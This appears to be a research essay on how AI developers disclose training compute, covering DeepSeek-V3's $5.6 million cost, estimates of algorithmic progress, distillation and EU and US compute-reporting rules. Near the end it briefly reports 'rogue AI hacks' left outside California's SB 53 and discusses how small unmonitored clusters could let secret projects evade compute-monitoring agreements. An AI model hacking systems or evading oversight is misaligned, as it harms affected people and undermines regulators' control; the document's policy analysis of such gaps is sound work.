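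Companies that let people download their models score higher on average than those that don't. One reason may be that they can keep less secret, since anyone with the files can count the parameters. But scores vary widely among these companies, and releasing a model doesn't guarantee that a company will explain how it made it. Wan and colleagues give IBM and AI21 Labs an average of 81, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of 30.

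The models with good public figures are therefore unrepresentative, and many of them are small. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calculates the compute of 13 small models in its appendix from their parameter and token counts. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B used the most, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. It trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra is about 550 times as large.

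Uneven disclosure affects estimates as well as the database's coverage, because researchers use open models to estimate the compute of closed ones. Epoch AI's benchmark method relies on a relationship between compute and scores fitted largely to Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. If the leading closed developers train more efficiently than that group, the method overstates their compute. Leaving their models out of the database could instead make the compute trend too low, since the largest runs may be unreported. There is no good reason to expect the two errors to cancel, and researchers can't tell from the open models which is larger.

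## DeepSeek-V3: a low reported training cost

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model, DeepSeek-V3, with a paper that gave unusually full figures for its training. The reported cost, $5.576 million, is probably the best-known number any AI developer has published about a training run. Within weeks people were citing it as evidence that American companies had wasted billions of dollars, that export controls on chips had failed, and that demand for AI chips would fall. The figure was probably accurate, but many readers compared it with totals that measured something else.

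### What DeepSeek reported

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed for this kind of training but slower links between chips. DeepSeek listed the GPU-hours for each stage and assumed a rental price of $2 each.

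| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The German technology site Heise pointed out in *DeepSeek* that the rent was hypothetical. DeepSeek also wrote in the paper that the total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component to see how much it matters. The total leaves out salaries too, because it covers only chip time.

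### Checking the figures

The standard formula gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over the pretraining chip-hours, that is 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip, about 35% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so utilisation measured against that peak was about 17%. The pretraining chip-hours would take 54 days on 2,048 chips, which is also consistent with DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months.

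Most of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, noted in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the model's size but not its token count. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens in the same GPU-hours, its chips would have run at 35% of their 8-bit peak, which would be impressive but perhaps possible. It is harder to believe that the true GPU-hours were ten times the reported number, because the chips would then have run at about 3.5% of their 16-bit peak, unless DeepSeek had also hidden a great deal of training text.

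The programmer Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek v3* that Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train as V3, on a similar number of tokens. Almost all of that gap comes from Llama's 405 billion active parameters, 11 times as many as V3's. Averaged over all the reported hours, Meta's chips each did about as many useful operations per second as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek therefore saved money mainly by using a design that needs fewer operations per token.

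Keeping the chips that busy was still an achievement, because mixture-of-experts models send a lot of data between chips and the H800's links are slow. Several months later, Meta got a quarter to a third fewer useful operations per GPU-hour when training its Llama 4 models, which are also mixtures of experts.

### How people read the cost

Willison concluded in December 2024 that a developer could train a frontier-class model, at least by that year's standards, for less than $6 million. This was right about the rental price of one final run, but many people took it as the cost of everything needed to be able to do that run, which would be badly wrong. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned that "the cited numbers are not yet true". The newsletter later added that its warning was mostly about the public reaction, since DeepSeek had been explicit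 about what it left out.

The stock market reacted a month later. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason at length before answering. A week after that, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. V3's cost was already known by then, so it can't have been the only cause. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and, unlike o1, let users read its reasoning. Amodei suspects this visible reasoning was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention.

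Investors seem to have expected cheaper training to reduce chip sales. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. He argued that a company that learns to train a given model for half the money usually spends the same amount as before, or more, on a better model, because better models are so valuable. Later evidence favours his argument. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released 21 months after V3, used nearly 300 times as much training compute as V3.

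### The run and the company behind it

Much of the public discussion compared DeepSeek's $6 million for one training run with the billions American companies spent in total. Amodei instead compared the companies' total resources. According to reports he couldn't confirm, DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that the major American companies had no more than two or three times as many. If the reports were right, V3's final run used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips for two months.

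Amodei also corrected his earlier statement, made in interviews, that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The reports had described a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. The difference matters because American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, treated these chips differently. The controls had banned the H100 from the start, allowed the H800 until October 2023, and still allowed the H20, which is less suited to training. DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally, but having H100s would suggest smuggling. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

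Some people took V3 as evidence that export controls had failed, because a Chinese company had built a strong model despite them. Amodei replied that the controls were not designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought they would matter when training required millions of chips, because a buyer can hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He also argued that better training methods make the controls more important, since each chip then provides more capability.

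V3's reported figures don't settle much of this. They show that 2,048 chips of a type that had been legal to export were enough to train one good model. They don't cover DeepSeek's other chips or how much better its models would have been with more. Amodei was also arguing for a policy that would hold back a competitor of his company, though he published his reasoning in enough detail for others to check.

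### Was the cost on trend?

Amodei argued that V3's cost was about what people should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year through better methods and hardware. V3 came roughly a year after the American models it resembled, so it should have cost a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, meaning that the Americans could have matched it with half their training budget. Together, these factors implied that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American models. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he concluded that V3 was on trend at best and probably not even that.

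Amodei's arithmetic is fairly sound, but he rounded in his own favour. If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much as V3, which is less than the eightfold difference he calls "on trend". But elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap in time at 7 to 10 months, not a year. If costs fall fourfold a year, and with the same factor of two for quality, V3 should have been 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper, which is near the middle of the actual range. So "on trend" seems right, while "probably not even that" depends on rounding the gap up to a year.

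The weakest inputs are the fourfold rate, which was a guess, and the judgement that V3 was worse by a factor of two. Amodei says Sonnet remained well ahead on Anthropic's internal tests, which readers did not have access to.

### What DeepSeek disclosed later

In September 2025 DeepSeek reported a training cost of $294,000 for R1 in a revised paper published in *Nature*. The sum covers about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours at $2 each, spent on R1, on an experimental predecessor called R1-Zero, and on preparing data. It excludes V3, the model R1 was built on. Adding V3's final training run brings the total to about $5.9 million. The R1 figure supports Amodei's guess, eight months earlier, that R1 had been very cheap to make once V3 existed.

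DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation, V4, in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of both V4 models, their token counts and many of their training settings, but its account of pretraining omits GPU-hours and cost. The compute figures in this table come from the standard formula.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
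| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3% below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The formula leaves out later training and the attention operation, which compares tokens with one another and takes a lot of compute on long documents. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on passages of up to a million tokens, so the true total could well be over the threshold.

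The compute used in DeepSeek's largest disclosed training run grew about threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. It would have grown more than eightfold at the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models. Amodei had predicted that export controls would widen the gap in chips, and the slow growth is consistent with that. But DeepSeek may also have put more of its compute into later stages of training, which these figures omit. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be about three to six months behind the best models on standard reasoning tests.

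Attention has since shifted from the cost of training DeepSeek's models to the cost of running them. In August 2026 a research firm found V4-Flash more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). A low price is weak evidence about training, since it also depends on the number of active parameters, the efficiency of the serving software and the seller's profit margin. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reported 552 billion parameters for V4.1-Flash, released in September, but that figure is the total, not the active number, so it isn't enough to work out the model's training compute.

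### How fast training gets cheaper

Whether V3's cost was surprising depends on how fast algorithmic progress normally lowers the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today will take 3 × 10^24 in a year. Amodei's fourfold rate isn't quite comparable, because it describes cost in money and includes gains from better hardware.

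The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives a much higher rate for more recent models. It measures how quickly models trained with less compute match a capability that earlier models already reached. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on the leading models' outputs.

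Scher took scores from an index of ten benchmarks and training compute mostly from Epoch AI's database. For each of a series of score levels, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. At those rates, the compute needed to reach a level halves every two or three months. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, did better with about a tenth of the compute.

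The results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and one critic argued that a method with such a spread couldn't be reliable. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16, though the average fell to 44, and the critic accepted that the second objection was wrong.

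Other objections are harder to answer. Recent models may do well partly because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which offsets some of the apparent saving in training compute. A method that selects the models with the lowest compute at each performance level will also tend to select models whose compute estimates are too low. In an early version of Scher's analysis, errors in the estimates for a couple of models were enough to raise the result to around 200-fold a year.

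Scher's overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200. He and the critic disagreed more about how much the method proved than about what would happen. When each predicted how much compute would be needed by September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025, their central estimates differed by less than a factor of two.

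If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16-fold a year, a developer 7 to 10 months behind the leader would need only a fifth to a tenth of the compute the leader used, so V3's cost was quite ordinary by that standard.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the historical gains. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the period, so most of the gain was still unexplained.

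The researchers then trained models of several sizes and found that the benefit of switching to the Transformer from the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time, grew with scale. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at the low end of their tests and 29-fold at a better level of performance. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. The move from the 2020 scaling law to the Chinchilla ratio adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else they included adds 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

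If this is right, a couple of old ideas that help more as compute budgets grow account for much of what looks like a steady stream of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues infer that developers with more compute have gained more from algorithmic progress than small developers. That wouldn't have put DeepSeek at much of a disadvantage, since V3 used about 250 times the compute budget in the extrapolation.

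The totals warrant caution. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and an earlier version of the paper reported a gain of more than 20,000-fold at a somewhat larger scale. The experiments also left out better training data and reinforcement learning, which may account for much of the recent progress.

### Why the estimates differ so widely

A newsletter post from Epoch AI, which gives its author's own views, compares many of these estimates. The main problem is a shortage of data, because each model in a study needs a release date, a comparable measure of capability and a figure for training compute, which companies often don't disclose. With so few models, one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would mean a 240-million-fold improvement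 in compute efficiency.

More elaborate statistical models have a different weakness, because they need assumptions to fill the gaps. One of the author's own papers assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. A critic calculated that correcting this might lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Nearly all the estimates also miss most of the progress in later training, for which there is very little public compute data.

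| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly reduction in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected pretraining changes, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Depends on extrapolation |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, for a forecast of 20) |
| Epoch AI | All training, recent models | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

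The rates in the table cover different years and stages of training, so they don't all contradict one another. A slow rate for pretraining before 2023 is compatible with a fast rate for catching up after reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's author thinks better data explains a large part of the recent gains. If so, "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name.

DeepSeek's own models give limited evidence of how quickly training is becoming more efficient. The company reports that V4-Flash, before any later training, beat the equivalent version of V3.2 on most benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it scored 68.3 to V3.2's 65.5. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2's experimental version took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so V4-Flash, which came seven months later, did better with about a third less compute. This implies that the compute needed for a given performance falls at least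 twofold a year. The true rate must be higher, because V4-Flash was the better model and DeepSeek evidently didn't design it to minimise training compute. It was trained on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, a ratio that makes sense for a model meant to be cheap to run.

### Distillation: compute that someone else paid for

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers many questions and the student learns to predict the answers, just as it would learn from any other text. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the words alone. Either way, the student gets clean, relevant examples and needs much less training than the teacher did.

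Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model BERT and used 3% of BERT's training compute. DistilBERT couldn't have been made without BERT, so the total compute needed to produce it was 103% of BERT's. Counting only DistilBERT's own compute would suggest a thirtyfold gain in efficiency.

When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the student's developer pays only for the answers, because the competitor has already paid for the teacher's training. Suppose a company buys a million answers of 8,000 tokens each from a rival's model with 100 billion active parameters. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating all the answers takes about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.05% of V3's pretraining compute. Adding that to the student's total would barely change it. The important omission is the compute used to train the teacher,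 which could easily be thousands of times larger than the compute used to generate the answers.

DeepSeek reports distilling its own models. Some of V3's post-training data came from an internal R1-series model, and the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for that stage don't include training that model. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match them. Estimates based on V4's parameters and pretraining tokens leave out the compute used to train the specialists.

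It is less clear whether DeepSeek also distilled its competitors' models. Amodei declined to take a position on the reports that it had. In the material published with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models in V3's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained a lot of it. Most developers who collect text from the web now have this problem to some degree, and nobody knows how much the generated text helps their models. DeepSeek's report on V4 names no specific datasets and, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* observes, does not confirm the suspicion that the company distilled GPT or Claude. A company would have little reason to admit distillation, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

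Researchers disagree about whether estimates of algorithmic progress should include distilled models. In a later study, Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify, because they wanted to relate a model's capability to its own compute. Scher included them because developers who are behind can use existing models to catch up. Including distilled models makes sense for estimating how soon a rival could match today's best model, but not for measuring how much a leading company's methods have improved.

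Distillation is also much more useful for catching up than for getting ahead. Epoch AI points out that it lowers the compute needed to reach capabilities the teacher model already has, but doesn't by itself produce new ones. A company that depended on its competitors' models could therefore stay close behind them at low cost as long as they kept improving and selling access. Its reported training compute would be a poor guide to what it could achieve alone if they stopped doing either.

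## Compute reports made to governments

DeepSeek chose which training figures to publish, and it left out GPU-hours when it described V4. A government can require developers to report such figures and can promise to keep them confidential. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union and several American states have adopted rules that impose extra duties on developers based on training compute. Only some of these rules require developers to report how much compute they used.

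| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What officials receive | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 | Notices of large runs and clusters, then answers to questions | No company's figures | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Training compute to two significant figures | A list of covered models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
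| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Incident reports and risk summaries | Safety documents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Disclosure filings and incident reports | Safety documents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### The American order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

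The department sent a mandatory survey to companies in January 2024. That September, it proposed quarterly reporting in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to say whether it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. It would also have to report acquiring a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The department would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The listed topics were training activities, security, possession of the model's parameters and safety test results. The list did not include an exact compute total, though the department could have asked for one.

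The cluster rule would have been a poor check on whether companies reported their training runs. At 35% utilisation, about 37,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. A cluster of that size is well under the threshold for cluster reports, so a company could have left such a run unreported without having to report the cluster either.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The survey answers remained confidential. In its Federal Register notice, the department disclosed only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that "all or virtually all models in use" had required fewer than 10^26 operations. The department had just surveyed the companies, so it may have given such a wide range to avoid revealing their answers.

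### The European notification

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate its total compute before a large pretraining run starts. If it expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the developer estimated it. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring its compute in case the total later exceeds the threshold.

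Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is much less capable than the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the model's capabilities or impact.

The AI Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act, includes a form for this, with fields for training compute, training time, energy use, and the type, origin and amount of training data. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this information, but the public can't. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data.

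These duties began in August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The public learns very little from these reports. Article 52 of the Act, reproduced online by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. A model's presence on the list suggests that its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission may have designated it for another reason. A model's absence is even weaker evidence that its training took less, since the developer may have obtained an exemption. So officials may know that one model took 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and another 4.0 × 10^26, but the public can't tell from the list which took more.

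### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model. These duties don't require developers to disclose how much compute they used. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about risks, which companies disclose and government bodies can verify. The compute threshold is used to determine which companies must supply that evidence. An outsider can infer from a company's filings at most that it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to.

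New York's RAISE Act also defines frontier developers by training compute, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's financial regulator will have broad power to make and enforce rules, so the regulator might eventually ask for more information about compute than the law does.

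The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul first signed, in December 2025, used the cost of compute to decide which developers to cover. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers agreed to replace this test with one of $500 million in revenue. Revenue is easier to check than the cost of a training run, which depends on an assumed price per GPU-hour, as it did in DeepSeek's case, and on which stages the developer includes. But a revenue test gives lighter duties to a well-funded start-up with many chips and few customers.

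Other states may add to these rules. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November, California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

Congress had passed no equivalent by 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could learn far more than a compute report contains.

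The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal body require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or of the "inputs" to developing them. Compute is the obvious input to limit. A cap on compute would give companies a much stronger incentive than a reporting duty does to interpret the rules for counting compute in their favour.

### What counts as training compute

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants developers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so DeepSeek could not give less weight to the 8-bit operations it used for V3.

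Synthetic data can greatly increase the compute total. Take the invented model with 100 billion parameters and 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining. Suppose the company has it write 20 trillion tokens of practice answers, then trains it on the best 1 trillion. Generating the answers takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on the selected ones takes another 6 × 10^23. The EU total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold, because the guidelines include the compute used to generate the discarded answers. A developer that counted only the operations used to update the model's parameters would get 6.6 × 10^24.

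If the company posted all 20 trillion tokens online, it could leave out the compute used to generate them. The European Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Few companies are likely to do this, since they would be giving the data to their competitors.

Developers can also leave out safety tests, exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers in reinforcement learning. They also don't have to count the training of a teacher model used for distillation. Under this rule, Meta could leave Behemoth's training compute out of Maverick's total, but it would have to include the compute used to generate any unpublished text that Behemoth produced for Maverick. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than its official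 compute total suggests.

When a company keeps training its own model, the result counts as the same model under the guidelines, and its compute includes the earlier training. DeepSeek could not report R1's 147,000 GPU-hours alone, for example, because it built R1 on V3. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the cut-off for a systemic-risk model is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, so the original developer's secrecy can bring a modifier under the rules sooner.

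Two developers could honestly report different totals for the same work. The European Commission allows a 30% error margin, so if a developer's estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be above or below the threshold. V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute falls in this range. Developers must also judge which activities contributed to a model's capabilities, because the guidelines don't give a complete list.

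Definitions also differ between governments. The proposed American rule covered any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, but did not mention generating the data. The total correctly reported for the invented model could therefore be lower in Washington than in Brussels.

### The case for thresholds and the case against

The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable criterion at present. Training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can estimate it before a run starts because they have to reserve chips in advance.

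Large runs are also hard to hide. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes 37,000 H100s, which would cost over $700 million at about $20,000 per chip, the price implied by the reports about DeepSeek's stock of chips. Chip sellers and power companies would notice an order of that size. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations needs only a tenth as many chips as one at California's threshold of 10^26, so it would be easier to hide.

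The main argument against a fixed threshold is that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 10^25 after 15 months. The threshold would then miss new models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

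As compute budgets grow, more models exceed regulatory thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising their thresholds.

These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator that wants to watch only the most advanced models should raise it as budgets grow, while one worried about a particular ability, such as helping to design a weapon, should lower it as training becomes more efficient. The EU's rules let the Commission adjust the threshold in either direction and add other indicators, but it would first have to decide which problem it is trying to solve. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) also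 recommend that regulators update thresholds and combine them with other measures.

Training compute thresholds also exclude most inference compute. The EU total includes inference used to produce unpublished training data, but not compute used after the model is finished. A customer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once. Two models with the same total could therefore pose different risks, depending on how much compute people use to run them.

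### The test case of Claude

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these had advanced the frontier, so the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53 did not cover models it was presumably meant to cover. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer under the law if it had trained one larger model.

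IT之家 reports that McCandlish said reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

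When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. If so, the proposal is unusually selfless, but he acknowledges that Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures. The lower threshold would cover more Claude models, though if progress is sixfold a year, it would offset only about 15 months of it. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, neither of which a compute threshold measures.

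The Claude figures are strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 is too high for a rule meant to cover every frontier model, but weaker evidence against using compute at all. A low compute threshold with a revenue test would cover most of the important models from large companies, and officials could then test those models directly to decide which need attention.

Lower compute needs are a bigger problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. One proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in training methods and have inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that if frontier models take less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last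 as long.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all. Its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and newer methods have since cut the compute needed threefold, training a model to match it would still take 10^26. The correction is fair, but the 3 × 10^26 figure and the threefold reduction are both guesses. Nesov had also guessed 3 × 10^26 for some of the smaller Opus models, and lowered that estimate after Anthropic's statement.

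Even if Nesov is right, a developer willing to train for a year could use a modest cluster. At 35% utilisation, about 9,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in that time, and about 900 could perform 10^25. Inspectors would have to track clusters far smaller than those the American order covered, and look beyond the leading AI companies, which together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. A secret project would normally need more compute for experiments to find efficient training methods, but Plan A would publish those methods, so the project could skip much of that work.

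## Public training-data summaries in the EU and California

Developers' reports to the AI Office are confidential, but Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act also requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model. California has a similar law, AB 2013.

Lawmakers wrote both rules mainly for copyright holders and other people whose material may be in the training data, so forecasters had little reason to expect much from them. Even so, the European summaries reveal surprisingly little about scale, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all give the same answer about how much text they used for their leading models.

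### The European form

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the standard form that companies must use. The rule covers general-purpose models, including those below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, training compute above 10^23 FLOP is one sign that a model counts as general-purpose, and models that anyone can download for free are not exempt. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

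Companies first state on the form how much data of each type they used. Text has three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The top band starts at 1 billion for images and at 1 million hours for audio and video. Companies measure the data after cleaning and filtering it but before training, and they may leave out datasets that keep changing. They also describe the content and languages and give the date they last collected data.

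The form then asks about sources, in varying detail.

| Source | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names if these are already public, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
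| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and some information about any others |
| Anything else | A description |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the company's public data of that type. Small companies can list fewer domains. The last part covers how the company respects requests not to train on a site's content and removes illegal material.

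The EU form doesn't require companies to report how much of their data came from each source. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, notes that a company that trained overwhelmingly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that licensed a single dataset. The European Commission did not require the exact mix because it wanted to protect trade secrets, and in its own notice it describes the size bands as "very broad".

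### One size band for every leading developer

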